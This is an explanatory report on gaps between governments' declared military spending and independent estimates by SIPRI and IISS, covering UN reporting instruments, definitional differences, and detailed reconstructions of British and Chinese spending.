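# Gaps between official military declarations and independent estimates by SIPRI and IISS

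## What states declare about their armed forces, and who checks it

Most governments publish a yearly figure for what they spend on defence, and about a third of them also report their military spending to the United Nations. These self-reported figures are declarations, and no international body audits them. Outsiders who want to check a declaration turn mainly to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in Sweden and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in Britain. Both institutes produce their own figures, called independent estimates, from public sources such as budget documents, official statistics and newspapers. These estimates often differ from the declarations, and the difference for the same country and year is called a gap.

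China is the best-known case. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about $246.5 billion. SIPRI's estimate for the same year was $335.5 billion, 36 per cent higher, and IISS's was $341 billion, 38 per cent higher, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a running comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A gap of that size may not be the result of dishonesty, and most of the work of checking a declaration is finding out what else could have caused the difference. Governments may one day declare other things in the same way, such as the computing capacity they hold for artificial intelligence, and the long experience with military figures gives some idea of how well outsiders could check those declarations.

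### Budgets and white papers

The most common declaration is the official defence budget, the amount that a state labels as defence in its published budget. China announces its defence budget every March; the figure for 2026 was 1.91 trillion yuan, 7 per cent more than the year before. A budget is a plan, so actual spending can differ from it without any dishonesty. Each state also decides what to count as defence. CSIS notes that the United States pays for its nuclear weapons through the Department of Energy, and that India runs its paramilitary police from the Ministry of Home Affairs. Analysts therefore use a separate term, military expenditure, for all spending on military purposes under a stated definition, whichever ministry or fund pays.

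Some governments also issue defence white papers, occasional policy statements that may include figures on forces and spending. China has published 11 since 1995, the latest in July 2019. Most of them divide the budget into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, but the 2013 and 2015 papers do not. The white papers from 1998 to 2008 compared China's spending with that of countries such as Japan and Russia, but no later paper did so until 2019. Governments choose when to publish a white paper, what to include and how much detail to give, and they can stop publishing them at any time.

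### The two United Nations instruments

The United Nations has tried to make declarations regular and comparable. Early UN proposals called for states with large militaries to cut their budgets and free money for development aid. The proposals did not lead to cuts, but they did lead to a standard form for reporting military spending, which the UN introduced in 1981 and now calls the United Nations Report on Military Expenditures. Its purpose has since shifted from reducing budgets to building confidence between governments, according to *Military Expenditure* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the scheme. Reporting is voluntary. Returns for the latest fiscal year are due by 30 April, and UNODA publishes them in an online database.

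A government can choose among four forms, which differ greatly in how much a reader can learn from them. The standardized form is a large grid with rows running from salaries and pensions to ships, artillery and nuclear warheads, and columns separating land, naval and air forces from central administration, peacekeeping and other categories. The simplified form keeps the four main headings (personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, research and development) for each service. The single-figure form gives only a total. A nil report is for states that have no military expenditure. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), the Secretary-General's compilation of that year's returns, contains 23 standardized, 23 simplified, 7 single-figure and 8 nil reports, plus one in another format. Armenia's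 return was a single sentence giving a figure of 549.4 billion drams.

Even the full grid can contain very little detail. Australia used it to report spending of almost 61 billion Australian dollars in fiscal 2024, including 14.1 billion on procurement. The grid has separate lines for aircraft, missiles, ships and armoured vehicles, but Australia left them all empty and entered the whole 14.1 billion under "other".

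In 2025, 66 of the UN's 193 member states reported their military spending, up from 58 in 2024 (UNODA 2026). The highest number on record was 81, in the reporting round for 2001, and the number never exceeded 46 in the five years before 2022, according to *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, a chapter by Wezeman and Wezeman in SIPRI's yearbook.

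The July 2025 compilation lists 62 governments, but most of the largest military spenders are missing. Of the top ten in the ranking by SIPRI (2026), it includes only Germany, France and Japan. The other seven (the United States, China, Russia, India, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia) accounted for 63 per cent of world military spending in 2025, on SIPRI's figures. A few returns came in after July, presumably including China's, since a Chinese return for fiscal 2024 is now available. As of the end of 2023, Wezeman and Wezeman found no US report since the one for 2015, and Saudi Arabia had never submitted one.

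China states that it reports to the UN every year, but CSIS could find returns only for fiscal years 2006, 2007, 2008, 2017, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024, all of them short.

UN staff reproduce the replies they receive. By making the figures public, the UN "encourages their verification and analysis", according to UNODA's *Military Expenditures*, but it leaves the verification to others. The 2025 compilation suggests how light the UN's own checks are. Its table lists Kuwait and Liberia, which both have armies, in the nil column beside Andorra and Liechtenstein. This is probably a mistake, but it was published. A UN return that matches the national budget does not confirm that budget either, because the two figures may well come from the same source. A guide SIPRI wrote for UNODA teaches officials to fill in the form from public budget documents.

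The UN's other instrument is the Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991. Governments report to it, again voluntarily, on seven categories of major arms: tanks, other armoured fighting vehicles, heavy artillery, combat planes, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles together with their launchers. The plane and helicopter categories include both crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

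Since 2003 governments have also been able to report small arms. The register mainly records transfers, meaning the exports and imports of the previous calendar year. The UN merely invites states "in a position to do so" to add their holdings of major arms, meaning those they have at a given date, and what they have bought from their own factories. Of the 70 states that reported for 2022, only 12 gave their holdings and 4 gave their purchases from domestic production, by Wezeman and Wezeman's count.

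The register covers the arms trade fairly well but national arsenals poorly. UNODA estimates that it captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently and an exporter's report can reveal a delivery that the importer did not report. A country need not report a tank it builds for its own army, because the tank crosses no border. Participation has recovered from a low of 41 states in 2021 to 71 in 2024 and 75 in 2025 (UNODA, 2026), though more than 110 took part in the early 2000s.

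The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have agreed to exchange fuller declarations than these every year, covering their forces, major weapons and military budgets. In 2023, 51 of them sent the data on forces and weapons. The states do not publish the data, so outside researchers cannot use it.

### SIPRI and IISS

SIPRI was founded in 1966, during the cold war, by people who believed that trusted, impartial data would help to calm tensions. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) puts the institute's operating income for 2025 at 112.6 million kronor. A quarter of this, 28.4 million, was a core grant from Sweden's parliament, and 78.9 million came from outside funders of particular projects. According to the same review, SIPRI publishes new data on international arms transfers in March, military expenditure in April, nuclear forces in its June yearbook,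 and the arms industry in December. The transfers database tracks the volume of major weapons that pass between countries, and the expenditure database goes back to 1949 for some states. The latest expenditure release, on 27 April 2026, put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion (SIPRI, *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge*, 2026).

IISS is a London charity funded by memberships, sponsorship, contract research and sales of its publications. It has published an annual survey of the world's armed forces since 1959. The current edition, *The Military Balance* (2026), covers over 170 countries in 544 pages and lists each country's personnel and equipment, along with data on its defence economy. It is the natural source for what countries hold, since SIPRI's weapons data cover what they trade.

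Governments and international bodies rely heavily on this work. The UN's 2025 compilation of spending returns contained 62 returns, too few to produce a world total, and the Secretary-General quoted SIPRI's figure of $2.72 trillion for 2024 when he introduced it.

SIPRI and IISS have no power to enter barracks, read ministries' ledgers or make anyone answer their questions. Every year SIPRI sends a questionnaire to finance and defence ministries, central banks and statistical offices, which can ignore it without penalty. SIPRI's *Frequently asked questions* ranks the institute's sources, with official data first: budgets, white papers, replies to its own questionnaire and returns to the UN. Next come international statistics that quote official data, from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and last come specialist journals and newspapers. The institutes compile their estimates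 independently, but largely from governments' own data, and SIPRI accepts that its data cannot be more reliable than its sources.

When official data do not cover everything SIPRI wants to measure, its researchers make an estimate and print it in square brackets. Four of the 15 largest spenders in 2025 have bracketed figures: China, Russia, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia. Each new release also replaces the earlier ones, so the figures in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) supersede all the spending data SIPRI had published before. The gap between declared and estimated spending for a past year can therefore widen or shrink even if the government has declared nothing new.

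### Why a declaration and an estimate differ

A country might declare defence spending of 10 billion crowns while an institute abroad estimates 12 billion. This gap could arise in three ways.

The government and the institute may define military spending differently. The country has a border guard with armoured vehicles and heavy weapons, which costs 2 billion and belongs to the interior ministry. The government regards it as police, but the institute regards it as a military force and includes its cost in the estimate.

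A state may leave some military spending out of its official defence budget. This is called off-budget spending. Some of it appears elsewhere in the state budget, and some appears in no budget. For example, an air force might buy 2 billion crowns' worth of fighter jets with money from a national oil fund, without the purchase passing through the defence ministry's accounts. The jets are clearly military, but the official figure would not include them.

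A state may also report a false number. For example, a defence ministry might spend 12 billion crowns from its own accounts and knowingly publish a figure of 10 billion.

Only the last of these is deception, because a government deceives with a figure only when it states something it knows to be untrue. In the border guard case, the published figures of 10 billion for defence and 2 billion for the interior ministry's guards are both correct. The oil fund case is less clear. The defence ministry did spend 10 billion, but the figure will mislead anyone who takes it for total military spending, and the government may welcome that. If the same government entered 10 billion on the UN form as its total military expenditures, knowing that this left out the jets, it would be reporting a false number. An official who passes on a wrong total in good faith is not deceiving anyone. SIPRI points out that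 in states with weak administration, poor record-keeping, unrecorded transfers between ministries and corruption can all distort the accounts.

In all three stories the gap is 2 billion crowns, or 20 per cent of the declaration. The gap's size doesn't show which story is true, because including a border guard in the estimate can create a larger gap than a deliberately false declaration does.

Real gaps are harder still to interpret, because a single gap usually contains several items, some of which offset each other, and analysts see only the net result. China's official budget omits some military research and parts of the space programme, according to CSIS, but it includes disaster relief and the offices and assistants of retired senior officers, costs that fall on civilian bodies in many other countries. Governments can also gain by declaring more when they have a spending target to meet.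 NATO's members agreed in June 2025 to aim for spending of 5 per cent of national output by 2035, and Jade Guiberteau Ricard, a SIPRI researcher quoted by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, sees a risk that the pressure to reach the alliance's targets will blur the line between military spending and other spending "related" to defence and security.

When an official figure matches an institute's estimate, the match is weak evidence that the figure is accurate. SIPRI and IISS start from official data, so a false number that no other source contradicts will end up in their estimates too. When the two figures differ, the institute may be wrong.

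To find the cause, an analyst has to identify the items that make up the difference. If the missing 2 billion crowns are in the interior ministry's budget for border guards, the disagreement is over what counts as military, and the analyst can settle it only by checking what each side's figure is supposed to cover.

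## Working out what a declared spending figure covers

An analyst has to adjust a declaration and an independent estimate to the same definition of military spending before comparing them. In the invented case of the border guard, SIPRI would count the 2 billion crowns only if it judged the guards to be "trained and equipped for military operations", its test for all paramilitary forces.

### What SIPRI and NATO count

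SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, the notes to its spending database, defines military spending as spending on the armed forces, including peacekeepers; defence ministries and other agencies engaged in defence projects; paramilitary forces that pass the test; and military space activities. It includes pay for soldiers and civilian staff, military pensions, social services for personnel, operations and maintenance, weapons purchases, military research and development, and infrastructure such as bases. SIPRI excludes civil defence and the continuing costs of past military activity, such as veterans' benefits, demobilising soldiers and destroying weapons. It also excludes what armed forces spend on non-military work such as policing (SIPRI 2026).

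These distinctions can be hard to apply. SIPRI counts a retired soldier's pension but not a veteran's benefit, though both go to people who have left the forces. Its own estimate for China includes soldiers' "demobilization and retirement payments", even though demobilisation is on its list of exclusions.

SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. It includes money, training, new weapons bought for the recipient and the cost of replacing donated equipment, but not the value of the donated equipment itself. A country that gives away fifty old tanks therefore adds nothing to its spending figure for them until it buys replacements. US military expenditure, the largest in the database, fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, which SIPRI attributes mainly to a sharp drop in financial military aid to other countries. The fall therefore does not represent a cut of that size to spending on America's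 own forces.

NATO's definition covers what national governments spend to meet the needs of their own armed forces, those of allies or those of the alliance. It too includes military pensions and research and excludes civil defence. It is stricter about paramilitaries, counting them only so far as they have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad in support of a military force. In 2009 France stopped counting the Gendarmerie, a police force with military status whose funding had moved to the interior ministry, as defence expenditure. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Finance and economics annual statistical bulletin* (2025) notes that this change brought France closer to NATO's definition and lowered its defence spending.

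The bulletin also allows a comparison of NATO's, IISS's and SIPRI's figures for three countries in 2024, in billions of dollars:

| Country | NATO | IISS | SIPRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 935 | 968.0 | 997.3 |
| Germany | 93.7 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| United Kingdom | 84.2 | 81.1 | 81.8 |

No organisation consistently gives the highest figure. NATO gives the lowest for the United States and the highest for Germany and the United Kingdom. All three governments publish detailed budgets, yet the highest figure for each country exceeds the lowest by between 4 and 9 per cent. Exchange rates may explain some of the difference for Germany and the United Kingdom, but they cannot explain it for the United States. A gap of less than about 10 per cent is therefore weak grounds for suspecting a government of misreporting its spending.

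When NATO's figure differs from SIPRI's, outsiders often cannot find out why, because NATO does not publish a breakdown. NATO's figure for Canada's spending in 2025 was $5.0 billion higher than SIPRI's figure of $37.5 billion, and NATO did not disclose what the extra money covered. The alliance's 5 per cent target may make such differences more common, because 1.5 of the 5 points can go on "defence- and security-related spending", and NATO has given little guidance on what that category covers. SIPRI cites reports that Italy tried in 2025 to include the cost of a bridge to Sicily.

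### The three measures IISS prints

IISS may publish up to three measures of a country's military spending: the official defence budget, its own wider estimate of total military expenditure, and a figure based on NATO's definition. For China it has used the first two. *Military Expenditure: Transparency, Defence Inflation and Purchasing Power Parity* (2022), an IISS paper, gives China's core budget for 2019 as 1.22 trillion yuan ($177 billion) and its estimated total as 1.64 trillion yuan ($237 billion).

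*Global defence spending continues to grow amid geopolitical uncertainty*, an IISS analysis (McGerty and Dewey, 2026), puts Russia's official defence budget for 2025 at $161.2 billion and its spending under NATO's broader definition at $186.2 billion. SIPRI's estimate for the same year was $190 billion, which is 18 per cent above the official budget but only 2 per cent above the NATO-defined figure. Comparing SIPRI's estimate with the official budget would therefore make the two institutes seem to disagree much more than they do.

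### How a British table misstated the disagreement over China

The Ministry of Defence bulletin published in December 2025 contains this kind of mistake. One table, titled "total defence spending", lists IISS's and SIPRI's figures for the ten largest spenders of 2024 side by side. For China, the IISS figure is $235.0 billion and the SIPRI figure is $313.7 billion, a difference of $78.7 billion. The ministry says such a difference is to be expected because no reliable figures for Chinese defence spending are openly available.

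The IISS figure, however, is for China's defence budget, not its total spending. It comes from the "Top 15 defence budgets" chart in The Military Balance's *Global defence spending* (2025). IISS notes under the chart where it has used something broader than a plain budget. The Russian figure adds military research, military pensions, paramilitary forces and items such as housing, while the British and German figures include military pensions and aid to Ukraine. China's figure has no such note, and the accompanying text refers to "China's defence budget". McGerty and Dewey describe the equivalent figure for 2025, $251.3 billion, as a "baseline" budget.

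IISS's wider estimate for 2024 was $325 billion, according to CSIS. This is in line with IISS's earlier work. Its total for 2019 was 1.34 times the core budget, and the same ratio applied to $235 billion would give about $315 billion. The comparison between the institutes then looks quite different:

- SIPRI's estimate minus IISS's budget figure: 313.7 − 235.0 = $78.7 billion
- IISS's wider estimate minus SIPRI's estimate: 325 − 313.7 = about $11 billion

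The IISS figure is less than 4 per cent higher on a like-for-like basis. The apparent disagreement comes entirely from which IISS measure the ministry copied.

The Russian row of the same table is further evidence against the ministry's explanation. Russia is also highly secretive about its military budget, yet the IISS figure of $145.9 billion is only 2 per cent below SIPRI's $149.0 billion. The two are close because the chart uses a broad measure for Russia.

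The table also omits a larger disagreement, over Ukraine, because it covers only IISS's top ten. SIPRI ranked Ukraine eighth in the world in 2024 with $64.7 billion, while The Military Balance ranked it fourteenth with $28.4 billion. The lower figure again appears in the list of defence budgets, with no note that it covers more than the budget.

The Ministry of Defence's *Background quality report* (2025), which accompanies the bulletin, says that the ministry often uses the statistics as context for its papers, press lines and briefings. It warns that NATO, SIPRI and IISS define military expenditure differently. Readers also need to know that IISS uses more than one measure within a single chart.

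China's "official budget" has more than one version. CSIS gives the announced budget for 2025 as 1.78 trillion yuan, while IISS's baseline is 1.81 trillion. The difference is probably defence spending by local governments, since the IISS paper lists "central + local" spending as the starting point for both institutes' estimates.

Once an analyst compares the right figures, the SIPRI and IISS estimates for China are close. Revisions in 2020 and 2021 narrowed the average difference between them from $20 billion to $7 billion. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both institutes started from research that Shaoguang Wang published in the 1990s, and an error in that research could survive in both estimates.

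### A British gap of £8.5 billion

Definitions can also produce a large gap in a democracy with detailed public accounts. For 2019, the UK Ministry of Defence reported spending of £38 billion in its own accounts and £46.5 billion to NATO. SIPRI had been using the ministry's accounts since fiscal year 2000/01. The two official series stayed reasonably close until 2012 and then diverged.

In 2021 SIPRI investigated the difference. In response to a freedom of information request, the ministry had listed six items that it reported to NATO on top of its core budget. SIPRI checked whether each item met its own definition of military spending, whether the core budget already included it, and whether the data would support a consistent series.

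| Item | Amount in 2019 | SIPRI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping money from a cross-government conflict fund | £0.2bn | Add |
| Military work of the intelligence agencies | £1.1bn | Add, using an assumed share |
| Armed forces pensions | £1.4bn | Add |
| Income the ministry earns from rents, sales and services | £1.7bn | Add |
| Extra costs of military operations | not separately estimated | Leave out, since the core budget already includes them |
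| Joint Security Fund, shared among several departments | no yearly breakdown | Leave out |

The intelligence figure needed the most guesswork. Britain publishes a single budget for MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence) and GCHQ (communications interception). SIPRI divided it in proportion to staff, which gave MI5 31 per cent, MI6 23 per cent and GCHQ 46 per cent. It treated MI5 as entirely civilian and assumed that half the work of the other two was military, so it added half of their combined share, or 34.5 per cent of the intelligence budget, to Britain's military expenditure. The staff numbers come from a parliamentary committee, but the assumption of one half is SIPRI's judgement, based on the agencies' descriptions of their missions. If only a quarter of MI6 and GCHQ's work were military, the addition would fall from £1.1 billion to about £0.5 billion.

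One set of ministry documents suggested that the core budget already included civilian staff pensions, while the reply to the information request implied that it did not. An outside think tank had put these pensions at perhaps £200 million, but SIPRI could not verify the figure and left the pensions out. SIPRI was also unsure whether some of the peacekeeping money was already in the ministry's accounts.

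SIPRI's new total was £45.8 billion, £0.7 billion below the NATO return. SIPRI thought the items it had omitted could explain the difference. The additions in the table come to about £4.4 billion, too little to raise £38 billion to the new total, so part of the rise must have another source. Even so, the exercise explains, in a fairly ordinary way, much of a 22 per cent gap between two declarations by the same government. The pensions and the peacekeeping money were already in public documents. SIPRI's old estimate was too low because it relied on the narrower declaration.

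### When SIPRI accepts official figures

SIPRI cannot examine every country this closely, so it generally takes national data to be accurate "until there is convincing information to the contrary". It makes its own estimates mainly when official data do not match its definition of military spending or do not form a continuous series. Only four of the 40 largest spenders in 2025 have figures in brackets, which mark estimates.

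A figure without brackets may still be incomplete. SIPRI prints its $7.4 billion figure for Iran without them, even though it believes parts of the country's drone and missile programmes are funded from outside the official military budget. A figure without brackets may also be partly estimated, as Britain's is if SIPRI still uses its 2021 method for the intelligence agencies.

When SIPRI cannot apply its own definition of military spending to every year of a country's series, it prefers to use one definition throughout. If two sources cover different periods, it links them using year-to-year percentage changes. Suppose a finance ministry's accounts begin in 2010 with spending of 100 million, and an older source that leaves out pensions shows 80 million for 2009 and 84 million for 2010. Spending in the older source grew by 5 per cent, so SIPRI would keep the 100 million for 2010 and divide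 it by 1.05 to get about 95 million for 2009.

This approach protects the trend but weakens comparisons between countries, and SIPRI warns that its data suit comparisons over time better than close comparisons between countries. For someone checking declarations, a change in one country's gap within a single edition of the data is usually more informative than a gap larger than a neighbour's.

A declared figure and an estimate also have to cover the same period. SIPRI reports calendar years for every country except the United States, converting financial-year figures on the assumption that governments spend evenly through the year. Britain's financial year starts in April, so SIPRI's figure for 2024 would combine a quarter of 2023/24 with three-quarters of 2024/25. SIPRI's latest figures are also often budgets or revised plans.

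### States that publish nothing

SIPRI leaves the entry blank for a country that releases no official data, because it wants every estimate to have some empirical basis. In its 2022 yearbook SIPRI reported finding relevant data for 152 of the 168 countries it had tried to cover for 2021.

For world and regional totals SIPRI fills short breaks in a country's data by assuming that its spending followed the regional trend. It considers this too uncertain when the silence has lasted many years, and it excludes nine countries from the totals for that reason. They are listed here with the year from which SIPRI dates the lack of data:

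- Turkmenistan (1999)
- Eritrea and Uzbekistan (2003)
- Djibouti (2008)
- Laos (2013)
- The United Arab Emirates and Yemen (2014)
- North Korea (2018)
- Sudan (2021)

Cuba, Syria and Venezuela are also missing from SIPRI's totals because it lacks the economic data to convert their spending into constant dollars. The IISS Military Balance lists Cuba, Eritrea, Libya, North Korea and Syria among the countries with too little comparable data for its global analysis.

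This method of checking works best on governments that disclose much of their spending but omit some. China publishes a budget, and researchers can argue over what is missing from it, but North Korea gives no current spending total, so they have no gap to measure. A government can avoid outside corrections by publishing nothing, and its blank entry may attract less attention than China's 36 per cent gap. Researchers then have to rely on other evidence, such as observable weapons and troops.

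Some countries that do not disclose their military spending have been large spenders. The last figure SIPRI published for the United Arab Emirates was $27.4 billion, which the Ministry of Defence adjusts for inflation to $37.5 billion, enough to rank between Australia and Italy in 2024. SIPRI's data do not show whether the country still spends that much. If it does, including it would raise SIPRI's world total by little more than 1 per cent, but would raise the $218 billion total for the Middle East by about a sixth.

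## Rebuilding spending from published budgets: China

China publishes its total defence budget every year but gives little detail about what it covers. SIPRI therefore looks for military spending elsewhere in China's published budget and adds it to the official figure. For 2019, this raised the total from 1,213 billion yuan to 1,660 billion, or 1.37 times the official budget. More than half of the added spending came from figures the Chinese government published under other headings. Most of the rest was SIPRI's estimate of military research, which depends on assumptions that outsiders cannot check.

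### Wang's method of 1999

In the 1990s most analysts agreed that China spent more than its defence budget, but their estimates of the true total ran from $20 billion to $140 billion. SIPRI commissioned a study to identify and measure the missing items, Shaoguang Wang's *The Military Expenditure of China, 1989-1998*. Wang, a political scientist then at Yale University, worked mainly from Chinese statistical yearbooks, trade newspapers and textbooks on defence economics. He concluded that the official budget was essentially the budget of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He then added military spending from other parts of the state budget and from the PLA's own businesses:

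- **People's Armed Police.** This paramilitary force keeps domestic order and guards the frontier. The Finance Ministry's yearbook printed its budget, though most foreign observers seemed not to know this.
- **Weapons research outside the PLA.** The defence budget paid for research at the PLA's own institutes but not at other agencies. For 1992–98 Wang counted 15 per cent of the state's general research fund and 35 per cent of a fund for developing new products.
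- **Construction.** Wang counted up to 5 per cent of the state's capital construction budget, roughly the military share in the first 30 years of the People's Republic.
- **Support for former soldiers.** He counted all the "compensation expenditure" of the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which went mainly to veterans and their families.
- **Subsidies to arms factories.** He assumed that a third of state subsidies to loss-making firms went to the arms industry, and that 60 per cent of this third kept plants idle or converted them to civilian work. That left about 13 per cent of the subsidies as military spending.
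- **Arms imports.** He used a US government agency's estimates.
- **PLA business profits.** He put these at 12 per cent of the official budget for 1994–98.

Wang's total was 1.7 to 1.8 times the official budget. He chose high values where he was unsure, and said the real research percentages were unlikely to be as high as his. He also added arms imports to avoid an underestimate, although according to one Chinese source the official budget already included them.

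### The sum for 2019

SIPRI used updated versions of Wang's method for two decades, and Tian and Su (2021) then revised it in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*. The amounts below come from the SIPRI yearbook chapter *Global developments in military expenditure, 2020*, by Tian, Lopes da Silva and Marksteiner. The right-hand column follows SIPRI's notes on its methods.

| Item | 2019, billion yuan | Source of the figure |
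|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget, central and local | 1,213 | Read from official documents |
| People's Armed Police, central and local | 124 | Read from published accounts (extrapolated from 2020) |
| Payments to demobilised and retired soldiers | 140 | Read from published accounts (extrapolated from 2020) |
| Research and testing outside the defence budget | 173 | Extrapolated from 2011–14 data, with 90 per cent assumed to be military |
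| Construction outside the defence budget | 0.1 | Extrapolated |
| Coast guard | 11.1 | Half assumed to be military, then extrapolated from ship numbers |
| Arms imports outside the defence budget | 0.5 | Estimated from Russian export figures |
| Total | 1,660 | |

The additions come to about 448 billion yuan, or 27 per cent of the total. (The rounded items sum to slightly more than 1,660 billion.)

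The police figure is well documented, but analysts disagree about whether it belongs in the total. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, also controls the police directly. An article in The Asan Forum, an online policy journal, nevertheless called it "puzzling" that SIPRI and IISS count the police. Without them, SIPRI's total for 2019 would be 1,536 billion yuan, or 1.27 times the official budget.

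The payments to former soldiers include demobilisation costs, which SIPRI's general definition excludes. Leaving out the whole line would lower the total to 1,520 billion yuan, but it would also leave out pensions, which the definition includes.

SIPRI has no coast guard budget to work from, so it assumes that half of the service's spending in 2015 was military, which gives 5.6 billion yuan, and scales this up as the fleet grows. It takes the ship numbers from The Military Balance, which IISS publishes. The method assigns the same cost to a large cutter and a small patrol boat. The result is also hard to reproduce. SIPRI's figure for 2019 is 11.1 billion yuan, but the average fleet growth it cites, 16 per cent a year, would give 10.1 billion. Perhaps SIPRI used each year's ship count instead of the average. The difference is very small compared with the total of 1,660 billion yuan.

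SIPRI's documents are inconsistent about the source of its figure for construction spending. Tian and colleagues list construction among the items with official information, but the methods notes describe an extrapolation from a budget line that China stopped publishing after 2006. At 0.1 billion yuan, the item is too small to noticeably affect the total.

Tian and colleagues stress that official information covers 91 per cent of SIPRI's total for 2020. It covers a much smaller share of the gap between that total and the official defence budget, because the budget makes up most of the total. Spending on research, the coast guard and arms imports accounted for 11 per cent of SIPRI's total in 2019, but 41 per cent of what SIPRI added to the official budget. The other 59 per cent was almost entirely money that China had reported for the police and former soldiers.

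### How SIPRI estimates military research

Research is the largest and least certain addition. SIPRI starts with the central government's published science and technology budget and subtracts the share received by agencies that report their funding, using the proportions for 2011–14. The remainder is a classified residual, meaning the part of a published total that the itemised lines do not account for. SIPRI assumes that this money goes to agencies that do not report, and that 90 per cent of it is military because those agencies have military and security functions.

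The 173 billion yuan for 2019 therefore implies a residual of about 192 billion (173 ÷ 0.9). Changing the assumed military share has the following effect:

| Military share of the residual | Research, billion yuan | SIPRI total, billion yuan | Multiple of official budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 192 | 1,679 | 1.38 |
| 90% (SIPRI) | 173 | 1,660 | 1.37 |
| 75% | 144 | 1,631 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 96 | 1,583 | 1.31 |
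| 0% | 0 | 1,487 | 1.23 |

Each ten-percentage-point change in the share of the residual counted as military changes SIPRI's estimate by 19 billion yuan, or a little over 1 per cent. Even if none of the residual were military, the estimate would still exceed the official budget by 23 per cent.

The size of the residual is uncertain too. Yerger, Hodgins and Ma recalculated it from the 2021 budget in *Estimating Foreign Military Investment* (2024), a Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory study. The central government's science budget was 379 billion yuan, and the agencies that disclosed their science spending accounted for 248 billion, leaving 131 billion. Yerger and colleagues kept SIPRI's assumption that 90 per cent of the residual is military, which gave 118 billion yuan of military research, far below SIPRI's figure for 2019. They attribute the difference to SIPRI's use of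 an old baseline, which it increases in line with overall science spending. Using 118 billion in the 2019 calculation would lower the total to about 1,605 billion yuan, as would cutting the military share from 90 to about 61 per cent.

The assumption that 90 per cent is military is also hard to test. Of the 117 central agencies that typically receive science money, 15 did not disclose their budgets. Yerger and colleagues name eight, including the Ministry of State Security, the space agency, the atomic energy authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Some of these agencies' work is presumably civilian. The Ministry of National Defence is also on the list, and if any of its science money is already in the defence budget, SIPRI counts that money twice.

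The estimate could also be too low, because it covers only central agencies. Yerger and colleagues argue that universities and state-owned arms companies also pay for military research. They cite the Harbin Institute of Technology, which spent 1.97 billion yuan, or 52 per cent of its research budget, on defence work.

A SIPRI researcher noted that an earlier version of the estimate was "rather large" and implied that China had one of the world's highest ratios of research spending to weapons purchases. This could mean that China puts unusual effort into research, or that SIPRI's estimate was too high.

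The method is also of little use for measuring changes from one year to the next. SIPRI's research figure fell from 173 billion yuan in 2019 to 157 billion in 2020. If SIPRI applied a fixed share to the central science budget, as it describes in its notes, the fall shows only that this budget shrank, not that China cut military research.

SIPRI describes using assumptions and extrapolations for its Chinese figures, although it states on the same page that its estimates are "never based on assumptions or extrapolations". It says, more fairly, that estimates of research spending can at present only be "educated guesswork".

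### What the 2021 revision changed

Tian and Su lowered SIPRI's estimate of China's 2019 military spending by 8 per cent, from about 1,802 billion yuan to 1,660 billion. This narrowed the gap with China's official budget by about a quarter, although the official figure had not changed.

The revision dropped or phased out several of Wang's items. Modern Diplomacy's *China's military modernization is a threat to global security* (2021), an opinion article that summarises the new method, gives some of the reasons. SIPRI removed business profits because President Xi Jinping had ordered the PLA in 2015 to close its remaining commercial services within three years. It left out subsidies to arms firms for lack of accurate data. It also found no conclusive evidence that China paid for arms imports from outside the defence budget, so it assumed that the budget covered them. Wang, with similarly little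 evidence, had assumed that the budget did not cover them.

These items were already small by then. Perlo-Freeman's *China's military expenditure*, SIPRI's account of its old method, puts arms imports at 10 billion yuan and business profits at 1 billion in 2015, and lists no subsidies. The construction estimate changed far more, from 57 billion yuan for 2015 under the old method to 0.2 billion for 2016 in the revised series. SIPRI had assumed that 4 per cent of the capital construction budget was military, which once seemed reasonable. When China stopped publishing that budget, SIPRI kept raising its own figure at the growth rate of earlier years, and the estimate ended up tens of billions of yuan too high.

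The police figure fell as well, from 156 billion yuan in the old series for 2015 to 105 billion in the new series for 2016. The old figure was an extrapolation from the public security budget, which may explain part of the fall. Payments to former soldiers rose from 70 billion to 98 billion. SIPRI also included the coast guard for the first time.

The revised estimate may still omit some military spending. CSIS lists several items outside the official budget that are not separate lines in SIPRI's sum, including defence mobilisation funds, recruitment bonuses for college students and the running costs of bases that provinces pay for. A 2006 report by the US–China Policy Foundation, which SIPRI cites, broadly matched SIPRI's list but added further local funding and some of the cost of officers' higher education. It concluded there was too little information for a reasonable estimate of the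 total.

### How the IISS estimate compares

IISS also starts with the central and local defence budgets. According to a chart in an IISS brochure, it then adds foreign weapons purchases, defence research and the central government's budget for the People's Armed Police. SIPRI also counts local spending on this force, and by 2020 it had stopped adding foreign weapons purchases.

In 2020 IISS published a review of its method, *Assessing Chinese Defence Spending* by Meia Nouwens and Lucie Béraud-Sudreau. According to Yerger and colleagues, the review assumed that 10 per cent of the budgets of government research institutes went to defence. That share applies to a broad category that includes many civilian institutes, whereas SIPRI's 90 per cent applies only to what remains after removing the agencies that report their spending, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. Yerger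 and colleagues think the IISS share is probably much too low.

Despite these differences, the totals are close. For 2019, IISS estimated 1.64 trillion yuan and SIPRI 1.66 trillion. For 2025, the two estimates were less than 2 per cent apart.

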